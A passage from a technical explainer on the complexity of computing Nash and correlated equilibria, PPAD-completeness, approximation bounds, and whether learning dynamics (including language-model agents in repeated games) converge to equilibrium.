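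### Why the problem is not NP-complete

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is satisfiability, where the task is to find values for a logical formula's variables that make it true, or report that there are none.

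Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is very unlikely to be NP-complete. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, explains Nimrod Megiddo's argument for this. If the problem were NP-complete, a fast program could turn any logical formula into a game, and another could tell from any equilibrium of that game whether the formula has a solution. Every game has an equilibrium, so even a formula with no solution would produce a game that has one. That equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula has no solution, because a computer can easily check an equilibrium of a two-player game. Complexity theorists think it very unlikely that every unsolvable formula has such a proof.

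The argument no longer applies if the equilibrium must have a property that some games' equilibria lack. For example, finding an equilibrium that gives the players at least a certain payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. A typical proof constructs a game that always has a poor equilibrium and has a better one only if a given formula has a solution. Players who want the best equilibrium, as payoff dominance recommends, therefore face a harder problem than players who will accept any equilibrium.

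### End-of-Line and PPAD

In 1991 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class for problems like Nash's, in which a solution always exists. Its central problem is End-of-Line. The points are all strings of n bits, and two circuits compute a successor S(x) and a predecessor P(x) for each point x. An arrow runs from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each point then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. The point 00…0 has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other point that starts or ends a path.

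With three bits, the arrows might be 000 → 011 → 101 and 110 → 010. The solutions are 101, 110 and 010. A solution always exists because the path from 00…0 must end. There are finitely many points, and the path can't revisit any of them, since no point has more than one arrow in and 00…0 has none. But with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the path may take almost that many steps.

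PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to End-of-Line. Problem X reduces to problem Y if one fast program turns any case of X into a case of Y, and another turns any solution of that case of Y into a solution of the original case of X. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and End-of-Line also reduces to it. If every problem in NP had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in PPAD would too, so PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. The main reason to think End-of-Line is hard is that its circuits can be arbitrary, and nobody knows a general way to predict what a circuit does without running it.

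### How a game can simulate a circuit

Finding an approximate equilibrium belongs to PPAD because one can be reached by following a path. Nash's 1951 proof used a rule that moves every strategy profile except the equilibria. In two dimensions, one can cut the space of profiles into tiny triangles and colour each corner red, yellow or black according to the direction in which the rule moves it. In a triangle with all three colours, the rule pushes nearby points in conflicting directions, so it barely moves any of them, which makes them approximate equilibria. The search for such a triangle starts at the only boundary edge with one red end and one yellow end, and crosses it into the first triangle. If that triangle's third corner is black, the search ends. If not, the triangle has exactly one other red–yellow edge, which leads to the next triangle.

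The reverse direction, from End-of-Line to games, is the surprising one:

1. Turn the End-of-Line paths into a continuous function whose approximate fixed points all reveal an end of a path.
2. Write the function as a circuit of simple arithmetic gates and feed its outputs back into its inputs. Any values that satisfy every gate then describe a fixed point.
3. Represent each value in the circuit by a player with two actions, 0 and 1. The probability that the player chooses 1 is the value.
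4. Choose payoffs that force these probabilities to obey the gates.

A gadget is a small group of players that simulates one gate. In the gadget for adding two values, players U and V hold the inputs, Z holds the output, and W is a go-between. If W chooses 1, it gets a point for each of U and V that chooses 1. If W chooses 0, it gets a point when Z chooses 1. Z gets a point for matching W.

Suppose U chooses 1 with probability 0.2 and V chooses 1 with probability 0.3. If Z chose 1 with probability below 0.5, W would choose 1, and Z would then always choose 1, which is a contradiction. If Z chose 1 with probability above 0.5, W would choose 0, and Z would then never choose 1, which is also a contradiction. In equilibrium, Z must therefore choose 1 with probability exactly 0.5.

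Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou used gadgets like this one to prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four or more players. Other proofs soon extended the result to three players, and Chen and colleagues extended it to two. In the two-player construction, each player has a pair of actions for every value it represents. Large Matching Pennies payoffs make both players spread their probability almost evenly over the pairs. Much smaller payoffs control how a player divides its probability within a pair, and that division encodes the value.

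Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder than finding any equilibrium, even when one with that property always exists. In a two-player game without special ties, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices sum to +1, so at least one has index +1. In the Stag Hunt, the two equilibria without mixing have index +1 and the mixed one has −1. Under a broad class of adjustment processes, only equilibria with index +1 can be stable, so they make better forecasts. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that finding one is as hard as a version of End-of-Line in which only the end of a path counts as a solution, not the start of another path. Finding the particular equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm reaches is harder still. It is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest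 problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Approximate equilibria

Players may be content with an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. To compare values of ε across games, computer scientists scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. With three or more players, some approximation is unavoidable, because the exact probabilities can be irrational. But in some three-player games, an ε-Nash equilibrium can be as far as possible from every exact equilibrium, even when ε is exponentially small.

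Chen and colleagues proved that the two-player problem remains PPAD-complete if ε shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions. If ε stays constant, the problem is easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that some ε-equilibrium uses very few actions. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the proof:

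1. Take an exact equilibrium. Nobody has to know what it is, because Nash's theorem guarantees that it exists.
2. Draw a number of actions proportional to (log n)/ε² at random from each player's mixed strategy, and let each player choose evenly from its own list of draws.
3. With enough draws, this changes the expected payoff of every action by at most ε/2.
4. Every action on a list was a best response before, so it is now within ε of one.

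An algorithm can therefore try every pair of short lists, which takes n^O(log n/ε²) steps. This is quasi-polynomial for a fixed ε, but far from practical. With 1,000 actions and an ε of 0.1, a standard bound gives about 1,700 draws per player, more than the number of actions.

Polynomial-time algorithms guarantee only much larger errors. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a simple one with an ε of 1/2. It picks any row, finds the column player's best response to that row, then finds the row player's best response to that column. The row player mixes evenly between the two rows, and the column player plays the one column. Each player then makes a best response half the time and can lose at most 1 the rest of the time.

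Better algorithms lowered the guarantee to 0.3393 and then, after fifteen years, to 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. Like its predecessors, the algorithm adjusts both strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains until it can make no further progress, but it then mixes the strategies it has found in a new way. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. For games that look the same to both players, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) also gets below 1/3, with both players using the same strategy.

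An error of 0.31 is large. In Chicken, payoffs range from 0 to 7, and when both drivers yield, either could gain 1 by daring instead, which is only 0.14 of the range. Both yielding therefore counts as an approximate equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't, because defecting gains 2 out of a range of 5, or 0.4, but it would count if the allowed error were 1/2. The guarantee also applies only to each player's average payoff. If every action a player uses must have a payoff within ε of the best available, the best polynomial-time guarantee for two-player games in general is 1/2.

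Polynomial-time algorithms probably cannot bring these guarantees arbitrarily close to zero. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein (not the Rubinstein of the electronic mail game) proved that, if End-of-Line takes exponential time, a hypothesis called PPAD-ETH, then for some small constant ε finding an ε-equilibrium takes at least quasi-polynomial time, essentially matching the search over short lists. No one knows where between his tiny constant and 0.3095 the problem becomes hard.

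The known guarantees get worse with more players. A simple algorithm for k players guarantees an ε of 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for ten players, and the ε guaranteed by later algorithms also approaches 1 as k grows. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, proved that under PPAD-ETH, for any constant ε below 1, finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time once there are enough players. This includes an ε of 0.99, even though every strategy profile is a 1-equilibrium. The result still holds if most of the players are allowed to violate the equilibrium condition.

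The proof starts with a game that is hard to solve approximately and builds a larger one in which players submit sequences of moves for the original game. A filter rejects most of the sequences, so the average payoff is close to 0. If the players' strategies don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, some sequence would give a payoff of almost 1 to any player who switched to it. So whenever enough players have no such switch available, their strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

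### What changed in October 2026

Many results about running times rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3SAT, a form of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most three variables. ETH holds that, for some constant c above 0, no algorithm can solve every 3SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it with algorithms that run in

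2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe. This exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, but it still grows faster than n^0.99.

The PPAD-completeness results don't depend on ETH. The results of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues depend on PPAD-ETH, a hypothesis about End-of-Line. The new algorithms also speed up End-of-Line, because a 3SAT formula of proportional size can describe it. They would have refuted a version of PPAD-ETH that required 2^(cn) steps. But Deng and colleagues point out that the original version lets the exponent shrink by a power of log n, and the new algorithms save less than that.

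Some results about equilibria with required properties did assume plain ETH. In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used it to argue that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest total payoff. They showed such an algorithm would solve satisfiability in roughly 2^√n steps, far faster than the new algorithms. Their conclusion therefore still holds under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker assumption that rules out running times like 2^(n^0.99). Brunner and colleagues show that many other ETH-based bounds also hold under it, with a slightly smaller exponent.

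In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) shows that, assuming PPAD-ETH, the search over short lists is close to optimal even when ε shrinks as the game grows. He uses plain ETH only for a separate result about free games, in which two cooperating players answer independent random questions.

Golowich's equilibrium result also assumed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, for which OpenAI has announced a proof. The conjecture is that some PPAD problems stay hard even when a solution may violate a small share of the conditions. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) states it for circuits whose values can be 0, 1 or undefined, where the claim is that it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a small constant fraction of the gates. If the circuit had only NOT and OR gates, leaving every value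 undefined would be a solution, so there is a third kind of gate with two outputs, at least one of which must be 0 or 1.

If the conjecture holds, it is also PPAD-hard to find a strategy profile in which almost all players are close to a best response, even if each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. Golowich's bound would then require only the PPAD-ETH assumption. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) studies models that use artificial money to allocate things like school places, and even rough solutions in these models would be PPAD-hard to find.

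### Correlated equilibria

The linear program for correlated equilibria is manageable when the game is written as a payoff table. With two players and 100 actions each, it has 10,000 unknown probabilities and 19,800 conditions. But the table can be far larger than the game's natural description. A player with 40 decision points and two moves at each has about a trillion strategies, which makes the linear program too large to write out.

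Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, proved hardness with an imitation game. One player picks a point x and tries to match the other player's point y, while the other tries to match f(x) for some function f. In a Nash equilibrium where neither player randomizes, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x only has to be an average of f's values at recommended points. A finite set with this property is called a fixed set, and it need not contain a fixed point. For example, if f rotates a disc by a third of a turn, the corners of an equilateral triangle around the centre form a fixed set, but only the centre is a fixed point.

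The proof prevents this by slowing f down, so that each point moves only a small part of the way toward where f would send it. The fixed points stay the same, but a short cycle must now lie within a small area, where f pushes all the points in nearly the same direction. Because a cycle returns to its start, these movements must cancel, so each is close to zero and the points are close to a fixed point. The proof needs several speeds at once to handle averages as well as cycles.

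A long enough cycle could still go all the way round in small steps, so the proof has to limit the support, which is the number of action combinations with positive probability. Without a limit, applying f about 1/ε times quickly gives an ε-fixed set. The main results depend on how exact the equilibrium must be and how large its support may be:

| Game | Correlated equilibrium to find | Difficulty |
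|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | Any exact one | Polynomial time |
| Game tree | Any one within a fixed ε | Polynomial time |
| Game tree | Any exact one | In PPAD, hardness unknown |
| Two-player game tree | Exact, with a specified limit on support | PPAD-complete |
| Game tree | One whose total payoff exceeds a target | Provably not polynomial time |
| Two players naming points in d dimensions | Error of 1/dᶜ, with support limited to a power of d | PPAD-hard |

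The results for exact equilibria of game trees come from Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, and assume that players never forget what they knew or did. In the last row, the required accuracy depends on the support limit, because a larger support makes a given accuracy easier to reach. Coarse correlated equilibria remain easier to approximate, because ordinary no-regret learning works in many games with huge strategy sets.

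### Whether a hard equilibrium can predict behaviour

The computer scientist Kamal Jain joked that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. The argument is that players who reach an equilibrium have in effect computed it, however they got there. If no computer can compute an equilibrium in a reasonable time, neither can the players, so the equilibrium doesn't predict what they will do.

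PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case. The proofs build games that encode circuits, and actual auctions or price wars may not resemble them. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed that a computer can usually solve a two-player game with random payoffs in polynomial time. But Chen and colleagues proved that adding small random changes to the payoffs of an arbitrary game doesn't generally make it easy to solve, unless PPAD problems have fast randomized algorithms. Hard games are therefore not just isolated cases, though they may still be rare in practice. Finding an equilibrium also stays PPAD-complete when every payoff is 0 or 1.

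A stronger reply is that many games have structure that makes equilibria easier to compute. Equilibria are easy to compute in two-player zero-sum games, and also in networks of players where each pair plays a zero-sum game. In anonymous games, where payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to equilibrium as one likes if the number of actions is fixed. Such structure answers Jain's objection for the games that have it.

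The reply that markets have far more computing power than a laptop is less convincing, because finding prices that balance supply and demand in a standard market model is PPAD-hard. Communication is another bottleneck. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that if each of two players starts out knowing only its own payoffs, finding an approximate equilibrium can require a number of messages that grows as a power of n. Later work raised the bound to almost n², about the size of the whole payoff table. These bounds don't depend on any unproved hypothesis, and they hold even if both players can compute anything instantly.

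Training AI agents against one another is also a computation, and developers can spend enormous resources on it. But if the time needed doubles with each extra action, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more actions. (The next section covers the conjecture that no efficiently computable learning dynamic always reaches a Nash equilibrium.)

A fast algorithm also doesn't show that players will reach equilibrium. Roughgarden notes that people don't make decisions the way a linear-programming solver does. Jain's argument is therefore a reason not to assume equilibrium play in every game, but it doesn't show that play in a particular game is out of equilibrium.

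An analyst can often test directly whether agents are in equilibrium, because checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. Given the agents' strategies and a payoff table of manageable size, a computer can work out how much each agent would gain from its best deviation. When the agents are neural networks in a complex game, the analyst has to search for good deviations, usually by training a new agent to exploit the others. If the search finds a large gain, the agents are not in equilibrium, but finding none doesn't prove that they are, because the search may have missed one.

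## Whether learning leads to Nash equilibrium

A common defence of the Nash equilibrium is that, however hard it is to compute, "the players will eventually get there". Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this turns a question about computation into one about learning. The defence works only if there is a learning dynamic (a rule for adjusting strategies from round to round) that players could plausibly follow and that reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Researchers have looked for such a dynamic for seven decades without finding one.

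### Where fictitious play succeeds

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player assumes that the other draws every move from a fixed mixture of actions, estimates that mixture from the frequencies of the other's past moves, and plays a best response to it. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games these frequencies converge to equilibrium strategies. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) lists other games where fictitious play converges, including nondegenerate two-player games with two actions each, and potential games. In a potential game, such as a congestion game, a single quantity that depends on all players' actions tracks the change in payoff of any player who switches actions alone.

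The frequencies of players' moves can converge to an equilibrium without the players playing that equilibrium. Suppose two drivers in Chicken both start by daring, and yield when indifferent. They see the same history, so they always make the same move. Each dares in about a third of the rounds, as in the mixed equilibrium, but because they dare in the same rounds, they crash about one time in three instead of one in nine, and get an average payoff of 4 instead of 4.67.

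Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that in zero-sum games the error of fictitious play after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so halving it would take at most four times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed games where it shrinks like t^(−1/k) for any whole number k of 2 or more. When k is 10, the game has 116 actions per player and halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. A linear program would solve the same game quickly. In potential games the worst case is exponentially slow, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

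### Cycles and spirals

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which fictitious play never converges. In one version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player gets 1 for matching the column player. The column player gets 1 for playing 2 against 1, 3 against 2, or 1 against 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3, and each gets an average payoff of 1/3.

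Suppose both players start with action 1 and switch only when another action looks strictly better. They play the first pair of actions for 1 round, then successive pairs for 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. The runs keep growing because each must last long enough to outweigh all the play before it. Eventually each new run makes up nearly a third of all rounds so far, so the action frequencies keep swinging. Exactly one player wins each round, so together they earn 1 per round, more than the average of 2/3 they would earn in equilibrium.

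Fictitious play also fails to converge in games other than Shapley's. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* proves that it generally can't converge by cycling towards a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two actions. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that it can fail to converge even in some games where players want to coordinate. Players who gradually forgot old rounds and sometimes deviated at random did coordinate in the long run.

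Gradient play, in which each player shifts its mixture slightly in whichever direction raises its own payoff, fails even in Matching Pennies. Suppose each player changes its probability of heads by an eighth of what it would gain by showing heads instead of tails. The row player starts at 0.6 and the column player at 0.5:

| Step | Row, gradient | Column, gradient | Distance from equilibrium | Row, optimistic | Column, optimistic | Distance from equilibrium |
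|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.112 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.125 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.363 | 0.140 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.425 | 0.450 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.294 | 0.631 | 0.244 | 0.531 | 0.525 | 0.040 |

With gradient play, the players spiral away from the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 12% per step. Each player responds to the other's current position, but the other moves at the same time. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

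The optimistic version replaces the current gradient gₜ with a forecast of the next one, which assumes that the latest change will repeat itself:

new strategy = old strategy + η(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁),

where η is the step size. Each player then responds to where the other is heading, and the spiral turns inward. Methods of this kind provably converge in finite zero-sum games if the steps are small enough, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, report. Here the strategies themselves converge, whereas ordinary no-regret learning guarantees only that their averages do.

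Learning rules without optimism often behave in more complicated ways. In the replicator dynamic, the standard model of evolution in games, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain that in a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, play under this dynamic orbits the equilibrium forever at a constant distance, by a suitable measure, but moves outward when simulated in discrete steps. Milionis and colleagues note that in other games, no-regret rules can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different play.

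### Players who can't see each other's payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) traced these failures to a lack of information. A dynamic is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy based on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, gradient play and the replicator dynamic are all uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled dynamic in a broad class always converges to Nash equilibrium, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

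The proof uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each have two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, who wants to differ from player 3, who wants to differ from player 1. In equilibrium, each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability.

1. Suppose players 2 and 3 are at 1/2 and player 1 has drifted to 0.52.
2. A slight change in player 3's payoffs alone would make this the equilibrium, because player 1 would then have to play 0.52 to keep player 3 indifferent. In that game, a convergent dynamic must leave player 1 where it is.
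3. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so it must also stay at 0.52 in the original game, where 0.52 is a mistake.
4. The same holds for the other two players, so nobody corrects its own drift. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability would require all of them to have negative real parts.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic dynamics without memory, and it requires the equilibrium to be stable in the strong sense of step 4. It doesn't apply when only zero-sum games or only potential games are considered, because a player's own payoffs then reveal enough about the other's. It also doesn't rule out uncoupled learning of correlated equilibria. Under Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest condition, rational players who know their own payoffs and the others' actions are in equilibrium, but the theorem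 shows that the same knowledge isn't enough to lead them there.

Learning rules that use randomness and a little memory can get around the theorem. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that uses only the last two rounds. A player repeats its action if no player changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. If the game has a pure equilibrium, play reaches such an equilibrium with probability 1 and stays there. Longer memory gives similar results for approximate mixed equilibria.

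But this is little better than blind search. If two players have ten actions each and there is one such equilibrium, they have to play it by chance twice in a row, which takes roughly 10,000 rounds. With ten players, it would take about 10²⁰ rounds.

### Which equilibria attract learners

The equilibrium that learners can reach in a game may not be the one an analyst has in mind. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if players who start close enough to it always end up there. For a broad class of no-regret rules, which includes multiplicative weights, only strict equilibria have this property. Chicken has two strict equilibria, in which one driver dares and the other yields. Its mixed equilibrium is not asymptotically stable under these rules, because no mixed equilibrium is strict.

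*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) examines which mixed equilibria pass a weaker test, in which players who start nearby need only stay nearby. It proves that if an equilibrium passes a robust version of this test, no small joint change can benefit every player. A player's benefit here counts only the strategic part of its payoff, which is what it gains by departing from its own equilibrium strategy.

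In Chicken, let a and b be the amounts by which the two drivers' probabilities of daring exceed 1/3. The strategic part of each driver's payoff is −3ab, so both gain if one dares more and the other less. Learning therefore tends to push them away from the mixed equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, where a and b are measured from 1/2, the strategic parts are 4ab and −4ab, so the players can't both gain. Players of this game who move gradually towards a smoothed best response can reach the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. Convergence to strict equilibria is faster, but a strict equilibrium can be worse for both players than another outcome, as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

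### When the equilibria form a loop

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply to dynamics that use everyone's payoffs. Milionis and colleagues found an obstacle that applies to these dynamics too. They used a variant of rock-paper-scissors with three actions per player, in which the equilibria form a closed six-sided loop.

In some games, any continuous dynamic must have starting points from which players cycle, stop somewhere that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached. The reason is similar to why a rubber disc can't be pushed entirely onto its edge without tearing if the edge stays in place. The edge corresponds to the set of equilibria, and the rest of the disc to the other points from which players might start.

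The game is degenerate, meaning its loop depends on exact ties between payoffs. But Milionis and colleagues also found a range of nearby games in which no dynamic of this kind converges to the set of ε-equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorems cover only dynamics that have no randomness or memory and that treat the whole set of equilibria as their target. The theorems do not apply to a rule that leads to one chosen equilibrium from every starting point.

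In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) found a similar loop in a zero-sum game where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is a quadratic function of all six. They studied first-order equilibria, in which no player can gain at first order from a small change in their own strategy. Reaching one is a common goal when neural networks are trained against each other. In this game, no continuous, deterministic method that stays put at every first-order equilibrium can guarantee both that play approaches the set of these equilibria from every starting point and that play starting near the set stays near it. The result covers gradient play, momentum and the optimistic methods that worked in Matching Pennies, where payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. It doesn't cover methods that use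 randomness, jump abruptly or are designed to reach only one equilibrium.

### Rules that converge but are hard to follow

Biggar and colleagues show that convergent dynamics exist for all nondegenerate two-player games. The simplest of these dynamics picks one equilibrium and moves every strategy profile straight towards it. A second family divides the space of profiles into slices, moves the profiles in each slice towards an equilibrium assigned to it, and bends the paths near the borders so that they join smoothly.

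Neither dynamic is a believable account of learning, because players would have to know the equilibria in advance. Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise. One step of the first dynamic reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and their algorithm finds an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. If players could compute a single step in polynomial time, they could therefore find an equilibrium, and so solve every problem in PPAD, in polynomial time.

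For the second family, an algorithm could pick a random profile and check whether the line along which the profile moves contains an equilibrium. The line does if the game has only one equilibrium, and almost certainly doesn't if the game has several. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so if the steps were easy to compute, this test would give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm.

They conjecture that if players could compute each step of any convergent dynamic in polynomial time, all of PPAD would be solvable in polynomial time. The conjecture is strong because it allows the dynamic to take exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker version for dynamics with an easily computed measure of progress. If such a dynamic existed, PPAD would equal CLS, a class within PPAD that most researchers think is strictly smaller.

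The general conjecture remains open, and they explain why it may be hard to prove. The usual approach would be to query a supposed convergent dynamic at various points and work out an equilibrium from the answers. But such a dynamic could take tiny, easily computed steps at exactly those points and move toward an equilibrium everywhere else, so the answers would provide no new information.

These are worst-case results, so learning may still reach equilibrium in a particular market or auction. But they mean that equilibrium can't be defended in general on the grounds that players will eventually learn it. Biggar and colleagues would replace equilibrium with the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamic, including cycles. That would predict the behaviour of players who learn in roughly this way, but not of players who reason about each other.

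### Learners who model their opponents

A player using fictitious play assumes that its opponent chooses each action with a fixed frequency, even though the opponent is learning too. A more sophisticated player forms beliefs about the opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game, including how the opponent reacts to past moves. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if such players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play best responses, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

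The theorem requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to anything that can actually happen. This probability can be small. Suppose a player gives the opponent's true, deterministic strategy a probability of 1%, and every rival hypothesis gives each of the opponent's actual moves a probability of 1/2. After ten rounds, the player's probability for the true strategy has risen to 91%.

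John Nachbar objected in 1997 that beliefs this broad tend to conflict with best responses. Suppose two players in Matching Pennies each believe that the other repeats some fixed pattern. The best response is to detect the pattern and exploit it, but a pattern detector doesn't repeat a fixed pattern, so each player's beliefs exclude the other's actual strategy. If the players' beliefs also include pattern detectors, the best response is to exploit detectors, which their beliefs still exclude. Nachbar showed that in many games players can't both learn and respond optimally after every possible history.

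In 2022, Thomas Norman proposed a partial repair that requires accurate forecasts and good responses only along the path that play takes. This works except in a class he called MM* games. In these games, any player who commits to one action, whichever it is, gets less than its minmax payoff when the others respond as they like best. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player who commits to heads gets −1, while its minmax payoff is 0. Shapley's game is also MM*, so the repair excludes two of the games in which simpler learners cycle.

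### A convergence theorem for language models

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this work to agents that don't reliably maximize expected payoff. In the model, an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and plays a best response to it. Kang argues that this fits language models better than exact maximization, because their outputs are random samples.

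Sampling costs little once the agent is fairly sure. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, that is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and it goes to zero as one hypothesis wins out. Kang proves that, with probability one, play from some round onward stays as close as one likes to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem assumes that:

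- the game is not MM*, and everyone sees all past actions;
- each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule over a finite menu of opponent strategies, which includes the true one;
- the evidence eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would call for different plans from the true one;
- each agent computes a best response to the hypothesis it has drawn, and carries it out.

The second assumption is the most demanding. The opponent is also sampling and updating, so its true strategy is its entire learning rule, and the menu has to contain that rule. This is close to the circularity Nachbar described. The theorem also gives no bound on how long convergence takes and doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach. By the folk theorems, that equilibrium could be permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

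Kang tested the idea with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, and games about shop promotions, helping someone who may shirk, and selling goods of uncertain quality. The copies chose their moves by one of three methods. In the first, the model gave a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded. In the third, it guessed the opponent's strategy from a list, and the procedure then simulated possible replies and chose the best. Kang ran each method 20 times on each game, with at least 200 rounds per run.

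The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium action pair, given as a range across the five games. The "target" rows count only one cooperative equilibrium, which the prompt described and instructed each copy to expect the other to follow.

| Test | Direct answer | Predict, then respond | Sample and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs given | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
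| Target, payoffs given | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Target, payoffs learned | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

The "any equilibrium" test is lenient, since mutual defection and mutual cooperation both pass in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Direct answers failed it only in the quality game when payoffs were given. The gap in the target rows is consistent with another of Kang's theorems. It guarantees that agents who think one move ahead will reach an equilibrium of the one-round game, but doesn't guarantee that they will reach one that depends on future rewards and punishments.

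Even so, the target results show that the agents can carry out a cooperative equilibrium once told about it, but not that they would find one themselves. The results also depend on a procedure that does much of the planning for the model. All five games have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, so the experiments don't show what these agents would do in Matching Pennies, where the theorem offers no guarantee.

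## Equilibrium with mistakes and wrong beliefs

Play can stabilize without reaching a Nash equilibrium, because players may keep making mistakes or hold wrong beliefs that experience never corrects. Nash's definition rules out both, but several other equilibrium concepts allow one or the other.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

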